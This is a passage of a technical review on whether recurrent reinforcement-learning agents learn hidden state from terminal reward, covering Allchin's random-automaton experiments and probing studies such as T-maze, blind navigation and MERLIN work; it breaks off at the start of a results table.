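Allchin also cites no_three_zeros, an easy task with four states, as evidence that the number of states doesn't determine difficulty. The string in this task must never contain three 0s in a row. The task is a weak example because an agent can play it perfectly without any memory by always sending 1.

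*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from a task with 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible hidden states. Agents saw a sequence of ten symbols, each one of four kinds, and had to reproduce it in reverse. The episode ended at the first mistake, and the agent then received a reward equal to the share of symbols it had reproduced. A GRU trained with PPO reproduced the whole sequence in 90% of episodes, whereas Allchin's GRU earned less than half of the best possible reward on mod_11, which has 11 states.

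The reward probably explains much of the difference. An agent that remembers only the last symbol earns a tenth of the full reward, and each further symbol it remembers earns another tenth. It can therefore learn the sequence one symbol at a time, even though the reward comes only at the end. But on the parity task, an agent that misses even one random symbol does no better than guessing.

### Control leverage

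Some permutation automata, such as mod_3, are learnable, so Allchin's first predictor combined permutation structure with a second quantity. Control leverage, L, measures how much of the benefit of full control remains when the agent controls only some of the steps:

L = (V_opt − V_random) / (V_full − V_random).

Here V_opt is the best success rate at the given control probability, V_random is the success rate of random play, and V_full is the best success rate when the agent controls every step. For parity at c = 0.5, the leverage L is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Leverage is also 0.5 for mod_2, so it can't distinguish the two tasks by itself. For the odd counters, leverage falls from 0.54 for mod_3 to 0.33 for mod_11.

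The predictor classed a task as hard if it was a permutation automaton with low leverage. Allchin compared these labels with results on 15 tasks, counting a task as hard if training the network on both the true state and the reward raised normalized reward by at least 0.20. The predictor separated the hard and easy tasks perfectly. The seven hard tasks were permutation automata with leverage of at most 0.50, while the two easy permutation automata, mod_3 and workflow_reconcile, had leverage of 0.54 and 0.52.

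The predictor's perfect score on 15 tasks is limited evidence, because Allchin had developed it on these same tasks and the dividing line lay in the narrow gap between 0.50 and 0.52. A proper test needed new automata. In a cross-check that predicted each task from the other 14, the predictor got one wrong, workflow_reconcile.

### The test on 153 new automata

Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols. In 103 of them, each symbol applied a random permutation to the states. In the other 50, Allchin drew each entry in the transition table at random. Up to half of the states were accepting. Allchin kept an automaton only if the best policy beat random play by more than eight percentage points and still failed at least 2% of the time.

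After making the predictions, Allchin used PPO with terminal reward to train a GRU on each automaton five times, from different random starting points. Networks of the same design represented the states almost perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so the design did not limit recovery. As before, a perception gap meant recovery below 0.5, here averaged over the five runs.

| Type of automaton | Number | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved | Mean probe gap |
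|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 5 | 4 | +0.13 |
| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 3 | 5 | +0.16 |
| Not permutation | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 | +0.35 |

Perception gaps appeared in 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 89%) and in 20 of the 50 others (40%). The odds of a gap were 7.6 times as high for permutation automata, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

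Leverage added little to the prediction. Among permutation automata, 79% of those with high leverage had perception gaps, compared with 86% of those with low leverage. The combined predictor would have flagged only the low-leverage group and caught 56 of the 106 gaps, while permutation structure alone caught 86 of them. Leverage measures how much an agent could earn by playing well, which may be a poor guide to whether training will teach it to track the state. Allchin now uses leverage only as a rough guide to how severe the problem is among permutation automata. The test also changed the definition of a hard task from one where training on the true state raises reward to one where recovery is low, which may explain some of the predictor's failure.

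The difference between permutation automata and the others held when the recovery cutoff changed. At a cutoff of 0.3, 75% of permutation automata and 18% of the others had perception gaps, and at 0.7, 87% and 52% did. The share of permutation automata with gaps stayed at 83% when a nonlinear probe replaced the linear one, and probing the networks on randomly played episodes raised it to 90%.

Allchin repeated the experiment on the first 33 automata with an LSTM, an older gated recurrent network. The LSTM had perception gaps on 22 of the 24 automata where the GRU had them. The gaps are therefore not specific to the GRU, but both networks are recurrent and were trained with PPO. Longer training might close some of the gaps, as it did for A2C on mod_3.

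The absence of this warning doesn't predict success. None of the structural properties Allchin examined separated the 20 non-permutation automata that had gaps from the other 30, including how quickly random symbols mix the states and how few states remain after the symbols have merged as many as they can. The credit bound doesn't explain most of these failures either, because early actions still influenced the outcome.

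The warning would be less useful for automata in general because it would rarely appear. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, but those with low leverage make up only about 1% of random automata that pass the same filter. Suppose one automaton in 100 were a permutation automaton and the rates from the test applied. About 40 of the 100 would have perception gaps, and only one of those would carry the warning. A developer could take the warning seriously but could not assume that an automaton without it had no perception gap.

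### High reward without the state

Automata rarely earned high reward without tracking the hidden state, as in Allchin's earlier analysis with fewer training runs. The 106 automata with perception gaps had a median normalized reward of 0.48, and only two reached 0.85.

Permutation structure doesn't predict these cases. Allchin describes the gaps in non-permutation automata as a mixture of successful shortcuts and ordinary failures to learn. In the permutation automata, agents usually neither represented the state nor played well.

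The count of two apparent shortcuts depends on the threshold for high reward. It would exclude an agent that used a shortcut to earn 0.75 of the optimum. Normalized reward also assigns 0 to zero reward rather than to random play, so a score of 0.85 is impressive on some automata and close to random play on others. Allchin tried a scale on which random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Agents then scored below 0.85 on 34 of the 47 automata whose state the probe could read, compared with 21 on the original scale. The two apparent shortcuts might also look less successful on the new scale.

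The sample gives little evidence about tasks where partial memory earns a high reward. Shortcuts could be much more common in a collection of tasks like the eight-step mod_7 than in Allchin's random automata.

### Adding a hold action to mod_5

Allchin added a hold symbol to mod_5 to test whether changing the task's structure would help, then trained three GRUs with PPO and terminal reward. Normalized reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from +0.17 to +0.27. The spread in reward between runs fell from 0.22 to 0.09. The probe gap was still only a little over half of the +0.47 that a network reached when also trained on the true state. More informative observations made up the remaining difference on this task.

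The modified task is still a permutation automaton, because holding leaves every state unchanged. Permutation structure therefore doesn't determine whether a task is learnable, and a small change in the rules can make a counter much easier to learn.

It is less clear that the agent benefited from being able to freeze the state. In the original mod_5, it can already stay at remainder 0 by sending 0s, and the optimal-play recursion shows that a perfect agent never does better by holding than by sending one of the two digits. But the environment also draws the hold symbol on a third of its turns, so it disturbs the remainder less often. This alone raises the best possible success rate from about 55% to 62% and accounts for the whole increase in leverage that Allchin reports, from 0.43 to 0.52. Holding might still help an agent that is still learning. Allowing only the agent to hold would separate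 the two effects.

### Automata from checksums and process logs

Random automata can't show whether permutation structure matters in practice, so Allchin also looked for automata in existing software rules and business records. An algorithm inferred each automaton from strings that Allchin had labelled as accepted or rejected.

Two machines came from code for checksum and divisibility rules, and both were hard. The first tests whether a binary number is divisible by seven. The algorithm recovered this rule exactly, so the machine is identical to mod_7 and gave the same results. This confirms that the method can recover a known automaton but adds no new hard task.

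The second was the barcode task described earlier, on which the agent did no better than random play. An EAN barcode is valid if the sum of its digits, with every second digit counted three times, is a multiple of ten. The machine needs 20 states to track the last digit of the running total and whether the next digit counts once or three times. If two running totals end in different digits, they still do after the next digit is added to both. A single random digit also makes all ten possible last digits equally likely, so the task is like parity with ten possible values instead of two.

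The other seven automata came from public logs of procurement, hospital treatment, billing, traffic fines, building permits and two sets of loan applications. None was a permutation automaton, and PPO learned all seven. Five had only two states and switched permanently from one to the other when a case reached a certain point. In the other two, the last few events determined the outcome.

These results suggest that ordinary workflows may be easier to learn than counters, but the sample is small and Allchin chose the checksum rules because they were likely to be hard. The inferred machines are also much simpler than the processes they describe. A two-state machine can record that a loan application reached approval without representing the documents, exceptions and repeated checks that an agent handling the application would need to track.

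### Other accounts of sparse reward

Researchers often call rare rewards sparse and treat sparsity as a measure of difficulty. Allchin's tasks all give their only reward at the end of the episode, so reward frequency can't explain why some are harder than others. Two other groups also argue that the structure of the reward matters more than its frequency, but they emphasize different features.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, studied tasks with necessary steps that earn no reward. They first showed that a task can be harder even when a larger share of its moves earns a reward. In a small grid, three of the 101 possible moves led to the exit and earned a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded moves increased the share that earned a reward, but agents moving at random then reached the exit less often.

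Molinghen and Lenaerts's main experiments used a cooperative game in which agents have to cross lasers to reach the exits. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that its teammates can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Crossing a laser earns no reward. They trained agents with five methods, including two, MASER and HAVEN, that try to identify useful subgoals. Neither did better than VDN, a simpler method without subgoals. When they rewarded each agent for crossing a laser, agents trained with each of the five methods learned to complete the game.

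On a smaller map, agents received the crossing reward after a delay of zero to four steps. They learned better policies when the delay was shorter, even though rewards were equally frequent in each version. This is compatible with PPO learning Allchin's latch despite a long delay, because a delay can slow one training method on one task without preventing another method from learning a different task. The laser game also doesn't test memory, because the agents see the whole board.

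Unrewarded steps don't always prevent learning either. PPO learned workflow_api even though its stages earn nothing until the end of the episode. That task likely differs from the laser game in how often an untrained agent succeeds by luck. In the laser game, several agents have to coordinate before any can benefit from the crossings, and a mistake can kill an agent and end the episode.

Malegaonkar and colleagues ask whether the reward depends on the memory the agent needs. In their MysteryPath task, an agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step returns the agent to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so it should remember which steps were safe. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes, and a network without memory succeeded in 6%.

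They then added one of two rewards during the episode, designed to occur equally often. A reward for progress along the path raised the success rate to 31% for the GRU and 75% for RetNet, another network with memory. A reward for returning to familiar squares reduced all five networks' success rates to between 2% and 7%, even though the best policy was still to head for the goal. The rewards differed in size, with 0.1 for each instance of progress and less than 0.001 for each return. That difference may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain why such a small extra reward made performance worse.

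Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the difference using reward machines, small automata that read the agent's observations and actions and output rewards. They call a task's reward structurally sparse if some machine can give every policy the same average return as the task does, without storing all the history needed to predict the next observation and reward. In a simplified MysteryPath, a machine with one state does this by outputting 1 whenever the agent reaches the goal. It keeps no record of the path, so the reward doesn't directly teach the agent which steps to remember. In the task of reproducing ten symbols, every machine that matches the returns has to store the sequence, because it can't identify the correct answers without it.

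By this definition, parity belongs with the ten-symbol task, because any machine that reproduces parity's reward has to track whether the count is even. The same reasoning applies to mod_2, so the definition doesn't explain why parity is harder than either mod_2 or remembering ten symbols. A reward can depend entirely on the right memory and still give a policy-gradient method very little help in building that memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that their theorem about reward machines describes which policies are optimal, not how training finds them. Allchin's account is about training, so the two address different obstacles and don't conflict.

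A terminal reward can fail to teach an agent to use information already in its memory. In another experiment, an agent sees an object near the start of a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. GRUs and LSTMs trained only on the final reward did no better than chance in all ten runs. Malegaonkar and colleagues probed two runs of each and could still identify the object, with scores of 0.93 for the GRU and 0.88 for the LSTM on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Untrained networks scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so the reward hadn't created this memory.

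An extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places raised the GRU's success rate on this task from 50% to 92%. On MysteryPath, the same kind of bonus raised the success rate of GatedDeltaNet, another recurrent design, from 17% to 63%, but the probe's score for the path rose by only 0.016. These measurements are rough because each condition had only two probed runs. They suggest that the bonus helped mainly by changing what the agents did and experienced, and that it did little to improve what a probe could read from their memory.

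## Recurrent agents that learned hidden state from reward

Researchers trained recurrent networks on tasks with hidden state long before Allchin's experiments. Several groups later examined such networks and found that their memory tracked the hidden state, even though reward was the only training signal. These findings count against the strong claim only to the extent that the reward resembled one given only at the end of an episode, and in most of the studies it came far more often.

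### From the T-maze to a standard baseline

In 2001 Bram Bakker proposed a memory test called the T-maze in a paper on reinforcement learning with LSTM networks. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. The signal disappears after the first square, and the rest of the corridor looks the same until the junction, where the agent has to turn the way the signal showed. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a hallway of length 10 and rewards of +4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.

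In 2015 Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone published a method that trains a recurrent network to predict the future reward from each action. By 2022 recurrent agents had become a standard baseline. Allchin cites a 2022 paper by Ni and colleagues for the view that they are a strong baseline on tasks with hidden state, even without a model of the environment. These comparisons measure how much reward an agent earns and don't test what information its network retains.

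### What networks learn in the T-maze

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) examined the agents' memory itself. They used Hausknecht and Stone's method to train five kinds of recurrent network on the T-maze. The agent received a reward of 4 for finding the treasure, −0.1 for bumping into a wall or taking the wrong arm, and 0 for every other step.

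Because of the wall penalty, the reward was not strictly terminal, but the network needs no memory to predict the penalty. The current observation and action are enough, because moving up or down in the corridor always hits a wall, wherever the treasure is. Only the reward for the final turn depends on the signal.

Training did produce an error at every step, however. After each move, the method adjusts the network's prediction for the chosen action towards

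r + γ × max Q(next),

where r is the reward just received, Q(next) stands for the network's own predictions for the actions available after the move, and γ is 0.98. Once the predictions at the junction improve, they become targets for the predictions one square earlier, and so on back along the corridor. All the information about the treasure still enters through the final reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues then estimated the mutual information between the memory and the belief state, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. A corridor of length 50 has 51 squares and two possible treasure locations, giving 102 possible states before the final turn. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached an estimated 6.5. At length 100, the best networks reached about 7.0 of 7.66 bits.

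Most of these bits are about the agent's position, which accounts for log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, while the signal accounts for only one. An estimate of 6.5 bits therefore implies that the memory held at least 0.8 bits about the signal. The agent doesn't need its position to act, since it can keep going right until it sees the junction, but the network needs it to predict the reward. With γ at 0.98, the treasure is worth 1.46 at the start of the corridor, 2.41 halfway along and 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting future reward generally takes more information from the history than acting optimally does. An agent trained only to choose actions might not have learned to count its steps.

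Return and mutual information rose together, with a linear correlation of 0.82 at length 50. The correlation pools measurements from throughout training, so some of it may only reflect that both rose with training. The information may also have risen partly because an untrained agent visits only a few squares, which leaves less for its memory to track. To check this, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement for the GRU on episodes in which the agent moved at random, so that training no longer affected where it went. The information still rose as training progressed.

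In the T-maze, the network only has to retain a single bit, which the random GRUs of Wang and colleagues could already do. A version of the maze with one or four extra variables gives better evidence that the reward shaped the memory. These variables drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, but the agent received noisy readings of them. During training, the GRU's information about the maze rose while its information about the extra variables fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy. An untrained network has no way to selectively retain the variables that matter for reward. Even after training, though, the memory of the agent with four extra variables held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

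The outcome also depended on the network. At length 50, the LSTM struggled to earn a high return, and its memory held much less information about the state than the other networks' memories did. At length 100, the GRU struggled too. Lambrechts and colleagues did not report a capacity bound, so it is unclear whether the LSTM could not represent the state or did not learn to. They also made the treasure easier to find. The agent explored on a fifth of its steps and moved right on half of those, instead of a quarter. The experiment therefore shows what a network can learn from a reward it reaches, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would reach that reward unaided.

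Even with these limits, the T-maze result comes close to refuting the strong claim. The main remaining doubt is that training may have strengthened traces of the hidden state already present in the untrained network instead of creating new ones. Mutual information counts any difference in activity that distinguishes two states, however faint, but the estimate is a lower bound and could have missed such traces before training.

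Lambrechts and colleagues also tested cases with real uncertainty. In one, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, so it couldn't be sure how far along the corridor it was. Information about the belief again rose with return, but the agent still knew for certain where the treasure was. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent had to climb using only noisy readings of its altitude. The results were similar, but the reward was the altitude itself, given at every step, so they are not evidence about terminal reward.

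### Networks that only predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, simulated experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The network takes no actions. It receives odours and rewards as input when they occur, and learns only to predict the discounted future reward. The reward always arrives in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is omitted on 10% of trials without any signal.

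Unlike parity, Task 2 requires probabilistic inference. Right after the odour, the probability that no reward is coming is 10%. If no reward has arrived by the time half of the rewards would have, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. After 2.8 seconds without a reward, it is 100%. Hennig and colleagues described the task with 25 states, which also record the time elapsed, so the belief state is a list of 25 probabilities.

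The researchers trained 12 GRUs on each task and tried to reconstruct the beliefs from weighted sums of each network's activity. In Task 2, the reconstruction explained 67% of the variation in the beliefs (an R² of 0.67), compared with 41% for the same networks before training. In Task 1, it explained 61% after training and 38% before. Each network's training target was a single number, so the objective did not directly require it to encode 25 probabilities.

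A network with only two units predicted reward about as well as a model that used the true beliefs, but its activity revealed much less about those beliefs. This illustrates the earlier point that a belief state is sufficient but not always necessary. The activity of networks with more units came to resemble the beliefs more closely, even though their predictions were not much better.

The comparison with untrained networks favours learning less than the figure of 41% suggests. Hennig and colleagues also froze recurrent networks at carefully scaled random weights and trained only the final layer. These networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear readout could recover the beliefs from them too. Their activity retained long-lasting, varied traces of each odour and reward, from which a readout could construct many different quantities. Being able to decode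 beliefs from a network was therefore poor evidence, on its own, that training had taught it anything about the task.

The trained networks differed from the frozen ones in how their activity changed over time. In Task 2, the belief should return to its resting value about 15 steps (of 200 milliseconds each) after an odour if no reward arrives. The trained networks largely did this, while the best frozen ones took around 200 steps. In both tasks, an odour should also affect the belief for longer than a reward does, and it did in every trained network. The best frozen networks showed no difference on average.

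Comparing the tasks gives even stronger evidence of learning. Every network trained on Task 1 responded to an odour for longer than every network trained on Task 2. The tasks differed only in whether some rewards failed to arrive, so the difference in memory must have come from training. In a third task, the reward was either small or large for five trials at a time. Between trials, the networks settled into different activity depending on the current reward size. This difference eventually faded, but it lasted through the longest gaps in training.

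These results show that a network can learn to track hidden state from reward without anyone labeling the state. They are much weaker evidence on the question in dispute, whether reward at the end of an episode can teach this. Hennig and colleagues joined 20 trials into each training episode for the first two tasks, so a Task 2 episode contained about 18 rewards, or roughly one every 30 steps. The network also received each reward as an input, so a reward both scored its prediction and showed it directly that the wait was over.

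### Blind agents that build maps

The agents with the most elaborate memory in these studies had to find their way through simulated houses without seeing them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave each agent the coordinates of a goal and a sensor for its own position and heading, but no camera or sensor for walls. They trained the agents, which had LSTM memories, with a version of PPO for about two billion steps. In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes, while agents without memory almost never did.

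The paper describes the reward as one for making progress and reaching the goal. For every action except stopping, it was

(reduction in distance to the goal) − 0.001,

with distance measured in metres along the shortest walkable route. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. On a 10-metre route, a successful agent thus earned about 10 for progress along the way and 2.5 at the end.

This reward arrives throughout the episode and contains information about the hidden walls. If the agent steps towards the goal but into a dead end, the walkable distance increases and the reward is negative. Malegaonkar and colleagues distinguish rewards by whether the immediate reward ranks the available actions correctly. The navigation reward often does, at least for forward steps. The agent never received the reward as an input, so at test time its memory had to rely on the agent's own movements. During training,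 though, the reward was close to the reward shaping that Allchin calculated from the true state.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from it. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same paths. The separate network could learn what houses usually look like in both cases, so the difference must come from the memory. A linear classifier predicted from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent had just hit something, and was still 96% accurate using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

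Two further experiments tested whether the stored information was useful. In the first, the researchers rebuilt the memory at each step from only the most recent observations. Agents performed better with longer memories, up to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Because a suddenly shortened memory might confuse agents that had trained with a full one, in the second experiment the researchers trained agents with a 256-step memory from the start. These agents also did worse than those with no limit.

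In the second experiment, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into another agent making the same journey. Path efficiency, a score that is 100% when every episode succeeds by the shortest route, rose from 63% for the first agent to 85% for the second, which cut out detours and took shortcuts. The fairest comparison is with agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. Agents with the transplanted memory scored 13 percentage points higher than both. The memory helped equally on the return journey, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. The second agent had been trained to use such memories, so although the transplant shows that the memory contained usable information about the house, the experiment with shortened memories is better evidence that the original agent relied on what it stored.

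The same kind of training didn't always produce a map. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of one in agents that also had a depth camera, and they suggest that sight allowed an easier solution. When they trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorized its shortest paths. They succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. Agents with vision can still learn some spatial code. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), an agent learned a maze from first-person views, and individual units came to respond to particular places. These results fit the weaker claim that what agents learn from reward depends on what else they could use to earn it.

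One could test terminal reward directly by training the blind agents with only the final reward of 2.5 and looking for the maps again. Failure would be hard to interpret, because an agent that wanders at random through a house may rarely stop at the goal. The agents would need enough early successes for researchers to tell whether they had trouble finding the reward or learning from it.

### Probing studies from 2025 and 2026

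Later work has mostly narrowed the earlier conclusions. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied a test that is stricter than decoding and that Mikulik and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained one network to convert the agent's memory into the correct belief and another to convert the belief back into the memory. The memory and the belief are equivalent only if both conversions work.

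A slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out shows why the second conversion matters. A win followed by a loss leads to the same belief about the machine as a loss followed by a win. If the agent's memory differs after the two sequences, it contains the order as well as the belief, and nobody could reconstruct the order from the belief.

In Kuo and colleagues' tasks, recurrent agents trained on reward alone usually earned nearly the best possible return, but the second conversion worked poorly. The first conversion worked well even on an untrained recurrent layer when the agent had to choose between two such machines. That agrees with Hennig and colleagues' findings in frozen networks. It also complicates the T-maze result on irrelevant variables. Reward can reduce the useless information in a memory without compressing the memory to the belief alone.

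A memory with too much detail still contains the state, so this result doesn't support the strong claim. The agents' failures on two tasks are more worrying. In the first, the agent could give up some reward to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Agents trained only on reward fell short of the optimum when the tiger moved and the sounds were unreliable. In the second, one of ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1, and the reward from an eleventh lever indicated which was the good one. The agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but didn't use the information consistently. Agents with an added prediction objective solved both tasks.

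These tasks all gave rewards during the episode. The slot machines gave one after every pull, and each attempt to listen for the tiger gave a reward of -1. Frequent reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to track the hidden state it needs, which makes it harder to attribute every failure in Allchin's experiments to the reward arriving only at the end.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy's memory holds only the part of the belief on which the best action depends, so the full belief may be the wrong thing to look for. It also predicts that the memory encodes how the value of the situation changes as the state changes. In a stabilization task, however, most memories trained on reward alone showed none of this structure beyond what a linear readout could obtain from the state itself. The T-maze results loosely fit the first claim, since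 relevant information rose and irrelevant information fell, but the stabilization result suggests that reward alone often doesn't produce the full structure the theory predicts.

Other recent work separates remembering an observation from working out what it implies. *ALER* (2026) used a T-maze in which rules can change what the signal means, for example by inverting it. When inversion was the only rule, probes could read both the signal and the required turn perfectly from the network's memory. When three rules applied together, the probes' score for the signal was still 0.98, but their score for the required turn fell to 0.70. It rose to 0.87 on successful episodes. Part of that rise is expected, because the agent took the required turn in those episodes, so any trace of its choice would reveal the answer. The pattern resembles the difference between Bakker's maze and parity, which requires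 more than storing the symbols.

The LSTM's trouble in the T-maze doesn't appear to be a general limit. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) linked several corridors together, each with a new signal, so that the agent had to replace its old memory. An LSTM trained with PPO succeeded completely in most versions. Lambrechts and colleagues had used a different training method and different corridors, either of which could explain the difference in results. GTrXL, a transformer agent, did poorly on the linked corridors even when it could take in the whole episode at once. It did well on another memory task with regular rewards and penalties, and the paper suggests that sparse reward made its training unstable. These experiments measured success, not memory, but they suggest that a network able to learn from frequent reward may fail when the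 reward is rare.

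## Adding observations and prediction objectives

Recurrent agents can learn to track hidden state from reward, but often slowly or incompletely. Researchers therefore often add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective such as predicting the next observation. The agent still learns from reward which actions to take, but training also adjusts its memory to reduce the auxiliary loss.

### How an auxiliary loss reaches the memory

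A few extra layers, called a head, read the memory hₜ at every step and make a prediction. Training compares the prediction with a target yₜ and minimizes

L = L_reward + α Σ ℓ(g(hₜ), yₜ),

where g is the head, ℓ measures the error and α sets how much the errors count. The errors change a memory weight w through the gradient

α Σ (∂ℓₜ/∂hₜ) × (∂hₜ/∂w),

so every step supplies a correction of its own.

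Suppose a network learning parity is trained to predict the true state after each symbol. After two symbols, it gets a correction that depends only on those two symbols, and after three it gets another. Random symbols later in the episode can't obscure what the network should learn from the early ones, as they can when the only reward comes at the end.

Researchers can train the network to predict the true state, if they know it, or to predict its own observations, which requires no labels. They can also change the environment so that the observations reveal more about the state. Better observations can help without any auxiliary loss, but the agent may still depend on them after training, whereas engineers can discard a prediction head.

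A prediction objective doesn't always require memory. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) analyses an objective in which the network predicts its own next memory. A network whose memory never changes predicts it perfectly while storing nothing, so the objective has to be used with another, such as predicting reward.

### MERLIN and the case against reward alone

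Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) argued in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* that giving an agent a large memory "is not enough", because reward is an inefficient way to teach it what to store. They compared an agent whose memory learned from prediction with two agents trained on reward, RL-LSTM and RL-MEM. RL-LSTM had an ordinary recurrent memory. RL-MEM also had an external memory, a table where it added an entry at each step and could later retrieve similar entries.

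The third agent, MERLIN, had a similar table but learned what to put in it by prediction. At each step it predicted a compressed description of its situation, corrected the prediction using the new observation, and stored the result. Training penalized differences between the predicted and corrected descriptions. It also penalized errors in using the description to reconstruct the observation, including the image, the agent's velocity and its last reward. MERLIN also had to predict future reward from the same description. The researchers blocked the policy's gradients from reaching this part of the network, but allowing them through made little difference.

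One test was the card game Memory, with eight pairs of cards face down and a point for each match. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, but neither reward-trained agent solved the game. In another test, agents had 90 seconds to find a goal as often as possible, restarting from a random place after each visit. In the largest environments, MERLIN reached it 24 times on average, compared with 11 for each of the other agents and 19 for human testers. A decoder trained on MERLIN's memory located the goal on a 15-by-15 grid with an average error of 1.67 units. Decoders for the other agents were less accurate.

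Most of these tasks gave rewards repeatedly. In the one closest to terminal reward, the agent saw a written instruction for the first five steps only, telling it which object to fetch from which room. The episode ended when the agent picked up an object, and the reward was 10 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one. MERLIN again did better than the reward-trained agents, and a decoder could recover the instruction from MERLIN's memory long after the text had disappeared.

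The reward-trained agents were at a disadvantage in the 3D tasks, however, because training carried gradients back through only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. The outcome of an action therefore couldn't directly change how the network stored what it had seen more than 20 steps earlier. MERLIN had the same limit, but its prediction objective trained it to store information as it arrived. Extending the limit tenfold improved RL-MEM on a few tasks, but RL-MEM still did worse than MERLIN and needed much more training. The card game is better evidence against reward alone, because there the gradients covered the whole episode and the reward-trained agents still failed.

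Wayne and colleagues wrote that reward should in theory be able to teach an agent what to store, given a large enough network and enough experience, but that the practical requirements were prohibitive.

MERLIN's memory also depended on reward. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the prediction of future reward or all the other predictions. Giving future reward too little weight in training made the stored descriptions insensitive to it, and giving it too much made them lose other sensory information. Auxiliary predictions didn't guarantee an improvement. UNREAL, an earlier agent that used them, did worse than both reward-trained agents.

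### What the network has to predict

What an agent learns to remember depends on what it is trained to predict. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) argue that predicting the next image may teach an agent little about its wider surroundings. The last few images are usually enough to predict the next one, so older memories barely affect the error and receive almost no gradient. They instead had a second network start from the agent's memory, simulate several steps using only the agent's actions, and then predict the image at that point. Predicting an image several steps ahead may require the agent to remember a building that is currently out of view.

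They tested this in a simulated city of coloured boxes, then trained decoders to recover the observer's position and an overhead map from the network's memory. Predicting further ahead made both more accurate, up to a point. One objective trained the network to distinguish the true future from other moments. Its memory gave the most accurate positions but poor maps, so a network can record where it is without recording much about its surroundings. A generative model, which learns a probability distribution over possible images, gave the best maps.

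The city experiment involved no reinforcement learning, because a fixed script controlled the movement. It also had no comparison network trained without prediction, so we can't tell from it how much of the map an agent would have learned from reward. In separate experiments, Gregor and colleagues added the generative model to agents that learned from reward in navigation and building tasks. These agents needed less experience to reach a given score. But the quality of their decoded maps varied widely during training, and the researchers suggest that the policy's gradients may have disturbed the memory or made it harder to decode. The blind navigation agents in the previous section learned maps without a prediction objective, but they received reward at nearly every step.

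### Stronger agents trained on reward

Later work showed that better training and network design could do much of what had seemed to require prediction. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) carefully tuned recurrent agents that learned only from reward. These agents did at least as well as more specialized methods on 18 of 21 tasks. They beat an agent with a learned predictive model on six of eight simulated robot tasks that hid either positions or velocities. They also solved two tasks whose sparse rewards depended on the whole episode, using about a hundredth of the experience a specialized method needed.

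They found that when the policy and the value function shared a recurrent network, the agent failed on both of the simple tasks used to test this choice, possibly because the value function's gradients overwhelmed the policy's. RL-LSTM, one of MERLIN's competitors, also shared its recurrent network this way, but it used a different kind of training method, so it may not have had the same problem.

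*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song et al., 2019) changed the network instead. Its GTrXL is a transformer with added gates that make training more stable. On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, with human performance set at 100, GTrXL averaged 117.6 after 10 billion steps. MERLIN had scored 115.2 after 100 billion, and an LSTM trained the same way as GTrXL scored 99.3. GTrXL did not use MERLIN's prediction losses, but its training on these tasks included a small auxiliary objective called pixel control, which teaches a network how to change what it sees. GTrXL still outperformed the LSTM on two other memory tasks where pixel control was not used.

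These results weaken the case that memory tasks require a prediction objective. They are less informative about whether agents track hidden state, because both studies measured performance without examining what the agents' memories contained. Many of the tasks also gave rewards throughout the episode.

### Training on the true state

Allchin tested the additions separately on hidden automata, where the true state is known. In one test, a GRU trained with PPO also had to predict the automaton's state at every step. The table shows how this changed normalized reward on the mod_k counters.

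| k | Terminal reward alone | Change after adding the state loss |
|---|---|---|
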